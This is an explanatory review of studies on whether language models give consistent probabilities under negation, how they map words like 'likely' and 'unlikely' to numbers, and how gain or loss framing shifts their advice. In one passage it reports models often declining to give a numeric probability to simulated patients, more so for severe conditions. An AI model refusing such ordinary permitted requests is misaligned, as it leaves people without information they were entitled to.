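The oldest of the tests on language models found large errors. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave 175 forecasting questions and the negation of each, in separate prompts, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several attempts. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 34 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10 points for GPT-4. The difference was more than 20 points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for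 GPT-4.

Some of the negated questions did not contain "not". For example, the negation of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" replaced "over half" with "less than or equal to half". Such a pair tests whether the model gives coherent answers about two complementary events, but it provides little evidence of how the model handles the word "not".

Measuring the effect of negation requires knowing how much the answers change under ordinary rewording. Fluri and colleagues also had the models answer several paraphrases of the same question, without any negation. The largest gap between the answers averaged 21 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 for GPT-4. Negation caused more inconsistency than paraphrasing in GPT-3.5-turbo, but not in GPT-4. However, the paraphrase figures are somewhat too high for a fair comparison because they use the largest gap among several versions.

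Zhu and Griffiths tested both of these models and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about combinations of the two events and checked whether the answers obeyed rules such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The Bayesian sampler predicts a result of b / (N + 2b) instead of 0, which is 8.3 points with the numbers above. For rules with two more added terms than subtracted terms, it predicts an error twice as large. The models' answers followed this pattern, and larger models made smaller errors.

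This suggests that the models pulled their estimates towards 50%, as people do. But Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern, and their data fit the theory of misread cases as well. They never asked for the probability of "not A" on its own, so their results contain no complement sums. If the Bayesian sampler describes these models, the models' complement sums would average close to 100% even though their estimates of small risks would be too high.

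*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with questions from prediction markets and news articles. GPT-4o wrote the negated questions, and another language model call filtered out any that were not true negations. The models again answered the two questions separately. A pair failed if its inconsistency was at least about as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

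The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation test on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. When the questions were reworded without negation, it failed on 56% and 53%, and the average size of the violations was also similar. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from answers that shift whenever the prompt changes. A researcher who had tested only negation could easily have attributed the mismatch to the word "not".

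### Forcing the answers to agree

The simplest way to make two answers agree is to have the model consider both questions at once. Fluri and colleagues told the models to write the opposite question and then answer both together. GPT-4's average miss fell from 10 points to 6, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 34 to 25. But their answers to paraphrased questions became less consistent, with the average gap rising from 13 points to 17 for GPT-4 and from 21 to 28 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

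Paleka and colleagues instead corrected the numbers after the model answered. Their system prompts the model for the probabilities of an event and its negation, finds the bets that would guarantee a trader the largest profit against the two answers, and uses the trader's prices as the new probabilities. For an event and its negation, this is equivalent to averaging the log-odds of the two implied risks. In the earlier solvent example, this method would combine the implied risks of 4% and 10% into an estimate of 6.4%, which is above the safety officer's limit.

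The researchers applied this correction to GPT-4o-mini up to four times. Its answers to negated questions became more consistent, but neither the accuracy of its forecasts nor its consistency on checks that the correction did not use reliably improved. Averaging can cancel random errors, but any error that both answers share remains. The correction would leave the Bayesian sampler's 10% and 90% unchanged, because they already add up to 100%.

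Consistency under negation was also an unreliable sign of accuracy across the forecasters in this study. On market questions, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.60 with error, so the more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On news questions the correlation was −0.36, so the more inconsistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Checks involving conditional probabilities were better indicators of accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 for one of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check, though such a forecaster would be useless to the safety officer.

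### Claims that nobody has settled

Models' probabilities also failed to add up to one for claims and their explicit negations. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models on 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each model rated a claim and its negation in separate prompts, and the researchers averaged five ratings for each.

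The sum of the two averages differed from 100% by more than 5 points in 86% of pairs, and by more than 15 points in 64%. GPT-4o-mini did best at the 5-point threshold, exceeding it in 77% of pairs. Llama 3 did worst, with sums off by more than 15 points in 91%. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference, and the average share of pairs off by more than 5 points stayed at 86%.

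The prompt may have contributed to these failures. The model had to rate its confidence that the statement was "correct, accurate, and truthful", and was encouraged to give moderate answers when unsure. A model could reasonably give both a vague claim and its negation low ratings because both are poor statements. Freedman and Toni report only how far the sums were from one, so their results don't show whether the sums were usually too low. The question "What is the probability that the solvent injures no worker?" is harder to interpret as a request to rate the statement's quality.

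### GPT-5 and later models

Imannezhad and colleagues put the election questions to GPT-5 and found almost no incoherence. They ran 553 sessions, each with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the human participants, and told the model to give an intuitive whole-number percentage as if the result were still unknown. The sum of the chances it gave for a Trump win and a Biden win differed from 100% by 0.004 percentage points on average, compared with 24.8 points for people. Each session contained three such pairs, or 1,659 in total. Since every answer was a whole number, an average this small means that at most seven pairs failed to add up to 100%.

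But GPT-5 had access to its earlier answers, because the researchers kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the conversation to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so after giving Trump a 55% chance in Ohio, the model could subtract that from 100% to answer the question about Biden. The researchers acknowledge that memory might help consistency. They expected the effect to be minor but did not test it.

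Other results from the same sessions give mixed evidence on whether GPT-5's probabilities were coherent because its earlier answers were still visible. In 18.8% of its answers about two states together, GPT-5 gave the combination a higher probability than one of the states alone, which is impossible. For most of these questions, its earlier answers about single states were no longer visible. This is consistent with the explanation, though combinations are also harder to judge. However, its probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states summed to a total that differed from 100% by only 0.1 percentage points on average, even though some of those answers were probably no longer visible either.

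*Latent Coherence* avoids this difficulty by asking every question in a new conversation. Its author, Potash, gave seven recent models short sets of records and asked about a fact that the records didn't state. In one example, a model reads several newspapers' reports on whether a factory will close, along with how often some of those newspapers were right in the past. It then estimates the probability that one newspaper is a careful source and, separately, the probability that it is a careless one. The correct answers are 25.8% and 74.2%.

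The probabilities of all possible outcomes should total 100%. The median difference between the models' totals and 100% was zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, 1 point for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 2 points for GLM 5.3. These differences are much smaller than those of the older models. Each model gave each answer without access to its other answers, so it could not have calculated one by subtracting the others from 100%.

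Better models are probably part of the reason, but the task was also easier. Many of the prompts stated every relevant probability, so a model could calculate matching answers in separate conversations. A forecaster has no such formula for the share of women in the Senate in 2035. Most of the questions also didn't use "not". One task used the opposites "careful" and "careless", and another asked the model to choose among three possible causes of a fault. Explicit negation appeared only in some questions about whether a statement was true. The paper also mentions a check on the main event and its negation, but the questions it lists for each item don't include the negated one.

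Probabilities that added up to 100% could still be inconsistent in other ways. In the newspaper example, the model can estimate directly how likely the factory is to close. It can also estimate this separately for a careful and a careless newspaper, then weight the two estimates by the chance of each. Both methods should give the same answer, but their results differed on average by 1.5 percentage points (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 6.1 percentage points (Claude Haiku 5.5). The direct estimates differed from the correct probability by 0.34 to 0.73 log-odds on average. An error of 0.5 log-odds would turn a 5% risk into about 8%.

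None of these studies asked a model about both harm and safety in affirmative and negated form. Some of the forecasting questions may have concerned harmful events, but the researchers did not compare good and bad outcomes. Based on the results, current models' probabilities for injury and no injury will likely add up to nearly 100% when the prompt contains good data. The results don't show whether this holds for a new solvent with little data, or whether the word "harm" changes the estimates.

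### Why small mismatches matter for rare harms

In the earlier example, the probabilities of 1% for harm and 98% for no harm added up to nearly 100%, but the second implied twice the risk of the first. For rarer harms, the ratio can be much larger. A 0.1% chance of injury and a 99% chance of no injury add up to 99.1%, but the second implies a 1% chance of injury, which is ten times the first. A company that uses the solvent in 1,000 factories would expect injuries at one factory based on the first probability and at ten based on the second.

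The table compares this pair with others, using the same inconsistency score as Paleka and colleagues. The score is based on a trader's guaranteed profit, and a pair fails if it scores 0.01 or more.

| Chance of harm | Chance of no harm | Sum | Implied risks of harm | Difference in log-odds | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 50% and 40% | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 49.1% | 99.1% | 50% and 50.9% | 0.04 | 0.00008 |
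| 4% | 90% | 94% | 4% and 10% | 0.98 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.1% | 0.1% and 1% | 2.31 | 0.005 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.91% | 0.01% and 0.1% | 2.30 | 0.0005 |

The score for a p and q pair is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)), where p is the stated chance of harm and q the stated chance of no harm. It is more sensitive than the plain sum near 0% and 100%. The pair 0.1% and 99% still passes, but it scores almost sixty times as high as the pair 50% and 49.1%, although both add up to 99.1%. The even rarer harm in the last row scores a tenth as much as the 0.1% pair, because a trader can earn very little from such unlikely events, even when one answer implies ten times the risk of the other.

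Log-odds show the tenfold difference in both rows, but only if the researcher leaves small probabilities unchanged. *Latent Coherence* reports its main comparison in log-odds after raising every probability below 1% to 1%, which would make 0.1% and 1% identical. Potash kept the correct answers for the main events and hidden facts between 10% and 90%, so this hardly matters for the study's own questions, but it also means the study can't show how the models treat rare harms.

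Medians can also hide serious errors. If 51 sums out of 100 are exactly 100% and the other 49 are 50%, the median miss is zero. In a milder example from *Latent Coherence*, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct and indirect estimates differed by a median of only 0.3 points but by 2.1 points on average, because they nearly matched on most questions and were far apart on a few. The paper reports only medians for the sums, so a model with a median miss of zero may still have had some sums far from 100%. A safety officer assessing one solvent needs to know how often such large misses occur.

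Rounding can hide a mismatch or create one. Suppose a model rounds every answer to the nearest 5%, and estimates the risk of injury at 7.4% in one conversation and 7.6% in the other. In the first, it answers 5% for injury. In the second, it rounds a 92.4% chance of no injury to 90%. The answers add up to 95%, although the two risk estimates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5's whole-number answers have a similar limit, since the smallest risk above zero that it could state was 1%.

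A model could give 0.1% and 99% because they are familiar numbers for a tiny risk and for near certainty. To test this, a researcher could ask it how many of 100,000 similar factories would have an injury in the first year and, in a separate conversation, how many would have none. Answers of 100 and 99,900 would be consistent. If the second answer were 99,000 instead, it would imply 1,000 factories with an injury, ten times the first answer. The researcher could also paraphrase each question to see whether the gap is larger than ordinary rewording produces.

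## What numbers "likely" and "unlikely" stand for

Even if a model's percentages for harm and safety add up to 100%, it may describe the risk only in words, and the safety officer then has to supply the numbers. Her two drafts, "likely safe" and "unlikely to cause harm", convey the same risk only if her numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100%.

When people supply the numbers, the total tends to be lower. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies in which laypeople put numbers on phrases in health information or said whether they preferred words or numbers. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) reproduces the review's pooled averages of 71.9% for "likely" and 17.7% for "unlikely". With these values, "likely safe" implies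 a 28.1% chance of harm, about 10 points more than "unlikely to cause harm". Both are far above the officer's 5% limit, but a company that accepted any risk below 25% would reject the solvent based on the first draft and approve it based on the second.

The averages varied widely across the studies in the review, from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

### Eleven phrases and nineteen models

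Early language models could hardly match phrases such as "likely" to probabilities. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, had GPT-2 and RoBERTa choose between a phrase that fitted a described situation and one that was wrong by at least 40 percentage points. GPT-2 chose correctly in 46% of cases and RoBERTa in 53%, about the 50% expected from guessing, while people chose correctly in 89.5%.

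Newer models give numbers much closer to people's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Each phrase appeared without a surrounding sentence. The basic prompt asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It also explained what each end of the scale meant, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered ten times for each phrase.

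The researchers compared the models' answers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 earlier studies. The phrases' averages fell in the same order for models and people, and nearly all models agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Few people read the word as 37%, since some take it to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%.

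Models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable", and for "likely" and "probable", and both gaps were statistically clear. The gap appeared to be larger for the two negative words, but the evidence for this is weak. Across the 19 models, it was larger by an average of 2.1 points, with a median of only 0.9, and the two tests of this difference gave borderline results (p = 0.05 and p = 0.067). The difference was not significant when models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the evidence for it suggestive.

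In that second condition, the prompt asked for a number and a three- or four-sentence reason. Most models' answers then varied less between attempts but stayed above the human averages. The difference between negative and positive words shrank in 13 of the 19 models. This was not a clean test of reasoning before answering, because the required format put the number first. Unless a model reasoned privately beforehand, its number was probably fixed before it wrote the explanation.

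Asking for an explanation sometimes made the answers worse. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the prompt's string of nested quotation marks.

### The risk each draft conveys

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposite words add up to 100%. If L is the number for "likely" and U the number for "unlikely", "likely safe" conveys a harm probability of 100 − L and "unlikely to cause harm" conveys U. The first exceeds the second by

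(100 − L) − U = 100 − (L + U),

which is the amount by which the two words fall short of 100. The table applies this to the four pairs of opposites in the study.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Extra risk in the "safe" draft, people | Extra risk in the "safe" draft, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likely / unlikely | 85 | 95.7 | 15 points | 4.3 points |
| probable / improbable | 84 | 91.3 | 16 points | 8.8 points |
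| very likely / very unlikely | 93 | 95.7 | 7 points | 4.3 points |
| certain / impossible | 98 | 99.9 | 2 points | 0.1 points |

To people, "likely safe" conveys about 15 points more risk than "unlikely to cause harm", and to models about 4 points more. "Probably safe" conveys more risk than "improbable that it causes harm" by about 16 points for people and 9 for models. For "likely" and "unlikely", the standard deviation across models was 5.4 points, larger than the average difference, so for some models the two phrases probably convey the same risk, or "unlikely to cause harm" conveys more.

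All of this assumes that people and models read the words in a sentence about harm as they do in isolation, but there is reason to doubt that. In the climate sentences that Smithson and colleagues analysed, the numbers readers gave for "very likely" and "very unlikely" added up to about 116%, compared with 93% in the table. With those numbers, the draft with the negative phrase would convey more risk rather than less, although double negatives may explain part of the reversal.

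The smaller difference for models is not stable either. Jackson and colleagues asked four models about phrases in medical questions, and the answers averaged 69.1% for "likely" and 19.2% for "unlikely". By these averages, "likely safe" would convey about 12 points more risk than "unlikely to cause harm", slightly more than the 10 points for people in the same table. The difference ranged from 6 points for Gemini 2.0 to 15 for Grok 2.0. These results could differ from those of Petridis and colleagues because most of the models Petridis and colleagues tested were newer, or because the questions here concerned patients.

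In the newer study, the models' pairs came closer to 100 because models gave both words higher values than people do. A higher value for "likely" means that "likely safe" conveys less risk, while a higher value for "unlikely" means that "unlikely to cause harm" conveys more. Based on a rough estimate from the paper's figures, the values for "likely", "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable" were together about 18 points higher for models than for people, an average of 4.5 each. If the 2.1-point difference compares the negative words with the positive ones, the negative words were about 5.5 points higher and the positive ones about 3.4.

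The officer could therefore read a model's risk estimate as too high or too low, depending on the draft's wording. Suppose people read "likely" as 67% and "unlikely" as 18%, while the model uses the words for 72% and 24%. (These values are invented, but their sums match the table.) If the model writes "likely safe", its estimate of the risk is 28%, but she infers 33%. If it writes "unlikely to cause harm", its estimate is 24%, but she infers 18%. Petridis and colleagues warn that "unlikely" can give false reassurance about side effects. By the same reasoning, "likely safe" would cause unnecessary alarm.

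### From a number to a phrase and back

The example above assumes that a model writes "unlikely" for the same probabilities that it reports when it reads the word. Petridis and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asking each model for a word or short phrase to describe each one. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. They repeated the procedure five times for each number and measured how far the final number was from the original.

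The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, and GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all did worse than that. The researchers could not distinguish Mistral 7B's answers from a random pairing of its inputs and outputs. Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones in the same family. For example, the average error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

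Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases. If its answers take k different values, it does best by dividing the scale into k equal ranges and answering with the middle of each. Its average error is then a quarter of a range's width, or 25/k points. GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its error could not have been much below 1.7 points. The remaining 2.8 points came from badly spaced values or inconsistent use of phrases.

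Some models did not choose phrases consistently. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts to describe the same number, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used only one.

Even the best result may not be accurate enough for a safety limit of 5%. An error of 4.5 points matters little at 50%, but it would turn 1% into 5.5%, which is over the limit. The averages cover the whole scale, so they don't show whether errors are smaller near zero. If a model uses one phrase for everything between 1% and 8%, a reader couldn't tell from that phrase whether the solvent meets the limit.

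The round trip also compares each model only with itself, so a model could pass by using "unlikely" for 35% every time, although most readers would take the word to mean a much lower probability.

### When the reader has a different number in mind

An earlier study found a much larger mismatch for "likely". Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen compared people's readings of 17 phrases with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and ERNIE-4.0 in dozens of scenarios. The differences were statistically significant for 13 of the phrases, according to the journalist's account *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon). They were small for phrases such as "almost certain" and largest in the middle of the scale. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader assumes about 65%. With those figures, "likely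 safe" in the draft would stand for a 20% risk of harm in the model's usage, but the officer would infer 35%.

Ballon reports that GPT-3.5 matched human readings better than the more capable GPT-4 in several cases. Replacing "they" with "he" or "she" in the prompt made the models' numbers vary less between scenarios, and translating the prompt into Chinese often shifted the numbers.

The mismatch depends partly on which people the researchers use for comparison. A typical reader takes "likely" to mean about 65% in Kejriwal's example and 71.9% in the medical review. The four models in the medical study averaged 69.1%, which is between the two, so applying a fixed correction to every "likely" that a model writes would be a mistake.

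A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much larger mismatch between people and GPT-4o. It gives "likely" a value of 0.655 for people and 0.000 for GPT-4o, and "very likely" 0.853 and 0.355. The human values come from a collection of 115 phrases with an average of 336 ratings each. To get the GPT-4o values, the researchers had the model answer science questions using phrases that expressed its confidence, then looked for the set of values that best predicted which answers were correct.

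This method measures how well a phrase predicts a correct answer, without asking GPT-4o what "likely" means. We would therefore expect a value of zero if the model rarely wrote "likely" and was wrong whenever it did. The result is a warning about calibration, since a reader who took "very likely" at face value would have trusted many wrong answers. We can learn little from it about what GPT-4o would mean by "likely safe", and none of the eleven phrases compared is negative.

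The same study does show that the values people give these words can mislead when applied to a model. Duan and colleagues used the human values to rank GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems by confidence. A randomly chosen correct answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. With values fitted to the model's own record, the figure rose to about 60%.

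Writing a number beside the phrase doesn't always remove the problem, because the order matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food safety document, describes an experiment with four ways of stating the same chance. With "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)", people tended to think of outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it. With "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first.

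Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested other formats on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*, using the ranges that American intelligence agencies prescribe, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". According to Petridis and colleagues, people's readings in this experiment followed these ranges less closely for negative phrases than for positive ones.

### The model's own opinion

Models also read other people's assessments, and their own beliefs can interfere. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thinks rain is, regardless of what the reader thinks. The sentences used 14 phrases such as "unlikely".

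On statements that were impossible to check, such as that someone's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models agreed with a randomly chosen person more often than people agreed with one another. The models' answers clustered around the most common human answer, while individual people's answers varied.

Other statements made true or false factual claims, such as which city is the capital of Peru. The six best models gave the same phrase a value 7.0 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The difference also depended on the phrase: it was 49.5 points for "possible", compared with about 5.7 for "uncertain" in most models. In a second set of 400 statements, the average difference was between 5.9 and 17.3 points for every model except the smallest, Gemma 2B.

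Suppose a toxicologist writes that a solvent is "unlikely to cause harm", and the model summarising her report rates solvents of this kind as dangerous. The model will probably assign "unlikely" a higher probability than she intended. If she writes "likely safe" instead, the model will assign "likely" a lower probability, which also raises the implied probability of harm. The model's rating of the solvents therefore creates a difference between the two phrases only if it affects one more than the other.

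Using background knowledge is reasonable if the officer wants the model's own estimate of the risk, but it is a mistake if she asks what the toxicologist concluded. An average shift of 7 points is larger than the 4-point difference between the two phrases in Petridis and colleagues' data, so a comparison of the drafts could easily measure the model's own estimate of the solvent's risk instead of how it interprets the wording.

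### Severe and mild harms

The number "unlikely" stands for may also depend on how bad the outcome is. Belem and colleagues list severity among the factors that affect people's readings, though they did not vary it. Andreadis and colleagues also expected severity to matter and pooled the results for mild and severe outcomes separately, but only six of the 33 studies specified how severe the event was.

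The severity of an injury could either lower or raise the probability a reader assigns to "unlikely". Severe injuries are usually rarer than mild ones, so a worker may take "unlikely" to mean 1% for lung damage and 15% for a headache (both figures are invented). But underestimating the risk of lung damage is a much worse mistake than underestimating the risk of a headache, so a cautious reader who thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 1% to 30% might choose a higher number for lung damage.

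Jackson and colleagues appear to have published the only test of how severity affects models' answers. In March 2025 they sent simulated patients' questions about ten phrases to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied both the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. The models often declined to give a number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined in 31% of cases and ChatGPT-4o in 93.5%. A severe condition multiplied the odds of declining by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63.

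When the researchers told the models to give a number every time, severity or anxious wording significantly changed the answers for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and phrase. Chance alone would produce about two such results, so the models do not attach a fixed number to each phrase. However, the count combines the two influences, and we cannot tell from it whether severe conditions raised or lowered the numbers.

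Severity might also affect the officer's two drafts unequally. "Unlikely to cause lung damage" names the injury and "likely safe" does not, so a reader may consider severity only when reading the first draft. If that raised her value for "unlikely" from 18% to 33% and left "likely" at 67%, the 15-point difference between the drafts would disappear. If it lowered "unlikely" to 5%, the difference would grow to 28 points. A researcher could test this by asking the reader what probability she assigns to each phrase, once for headaches and once for lung damage, and telling her how common each injury is among workers who use similar solvents.

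## How the wording of a known probability changes risk ratings and advice

If the assessment gives an exact probability, the safety officer no longer has to turn words into numbers. A 5% chance of injury is the same risk as a 95% chance of no injury, but if she asks a model whether to approve the solvent, its advice could depend on which figure she gives it.

### Advice on 240 decisions

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with 240 invented decisions about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal matters. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not.

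Each decision appeared in versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. Seven models read each version in a separate conversation and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They also rated the risk of the action and their confidence in the recommendation, both from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) switched between "yes" and "no", so counting only these reversals would greatly understate the effect of wording. The other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The answer changed from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. At least 92% of the changes were therefore towards more cautious advice under the loss wording.

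Risk ratings were 0.285 points higher on average under the loss wording. This shift is small given that the advice changed in a third of cases, but a small shift may be enough to change a model's answer when it is already close to the border between "uncertain" and "no".

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
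| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, raises the average considerably. Without it, the recommendation changed in about 27% of comparisons. The table also shows that models whose risk ratings moved less did not always change their advice less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, although its risk ratings moved only a third as far.

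Risk ratings rose more when success was less likely. The rise was 0.535 points when success had a 20% chance, 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. If the models had simply overlooked the word "not", we would see the opposite pattern. At a 20% chance of success, the negated wording was "an 80% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome". A model that missed the "not" would treat success as likely and rate the action as less risky than under the gain wording.

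The rise was roughly proportional to the chance of failure. This may be because models rating a risk give too little weight to a failure that the prompt leaves unstated, so they would underestimate the risk more under the gain wording when failure is more likely. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The models' confidence in their advice followed a similar pattern. It was 0.794 points higher under the loss wording when the chance of success was 20%, and 0.138 points lower when the chance was 80%.

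Readers could see some of these differences in the text. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced which. On a five-point scale, they judged that responses to the loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). Those responses did not sound significantly more certain, even though the models had rated themselves as more confident. The raters agreed only moderately, so their averages are more informative than their judgment of any single response.

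### Chance and choice of prompt

Models sometimes change their advice even when the prompt stays the same. To measure how often, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions as more conversational messages and sent each version to three models three times. Two answers to the same message disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while an answer to the gain wording disagreed with an answer to the loss wording in 34.3%, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

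The conversational style made little difference on average, but the results for individual models may not hold for other prompts. In the conversational messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%. On the full benchmark, however, Gemini changed its recommendation more often than Claude. A company that chose the steadier of these two models based on one set of prompts might find that the other is steadier on the company's own prompts.

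### A negated success is not a negated harm

The loss wording negates a good outcome. For the solvent, the equivalent pair would be "will be safe" and "will not be safe". The officer's second draft, "unlikely to cause harm", negates a bad outcome, and the benchmark contains no wording of that kind.

Changing "a 60% chance that it will" to "a 40% chance that it will not" adds a "not", turns good news into bad, and changes the number. Any of these differences could make a model more cautious.

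A negated harm would help separate these two explanations. "A 95% chance that the solvent will injure nobody" contains a negation but is good news. If negation itself makes models cautious, they should rate this as riskier than "a 5% chance that the solvent will injure somebody". If they react to the mention of a bad event, they should rate it as less risky. A researcher could adapt the four-question test described earlier by supplying the probability and asking for a risk rating.

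The benchmark also includes no probabilities of failure below 20%, whereas the officer's limit is 5%. If the trend across the four levels continued, the wording would matter very little for a solvent that is 95% likely to be safe. But a model may rate a 5% chance of injury as riskier than a 5% chance that a startup makes no money.

Some of the changes in advice may be reasonable, because good advice depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. Most of the scenarios don't specify this, but the wording can reveal how worried the person is.

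### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect in two ways. In the first, they replaced the sentence about the probability with a standard sentence that gave both figures, such as a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. In the second, they kept the original sentence and instructed the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them, whether the wording was positive or negative.

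| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational message | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| With an instruction to allow for framing | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

Stating both probabilities worked better than the instruction because the standard sentence is the same whether the user began with the chance of success or the chance of failure, so the model receives identical prompts. The remaining 6.7% is about what we would expect from sending any message twice. The instruction keeps the original wording and relies on models to correct for it, which they did only in part.

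The standard sentence is a practical remedy, but its success doesn't show that giving a model both figures removes the effect of framing. The sentence always gives the chance of success first, and the advice might differ if the chance of failure came first. In a medical experiment on people, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, those who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. Those who saw only mortality figures were less inclined to choose it.

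The missing figure may still matter. As noted earlier, people choose differently when the sure option also mentions the 400 people who are not saved. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes a theory that would explain this. In this theory, the gamble puts people off because its description mentions that some might not be saved, while the usual description of the sure option does not. A researcher could test whether models behave the same way by stating both probabilities in both orders.

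These results don't show that the advice improved, because Zhang and colleagues measured whether it was consistent, and most of their scenarios have no correct answer.

### Sure options, gambles and extra information

Framing effects can be much larger when a model must choose between a sure option and a gamble. The table gives the full results of the study by Chandramouli and Gernand, in which models could read cards with more facts before choosing. It shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the sure option under loss wording, across four scenarios. The scenarios put 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 at risk.

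| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Beyond two cards, results differed between models, and the gap grew again for Qwen3 235B and GPT-4o-mini as more cards were added. The researchers had decided in advance to call a gap negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 235B with two met this standard.

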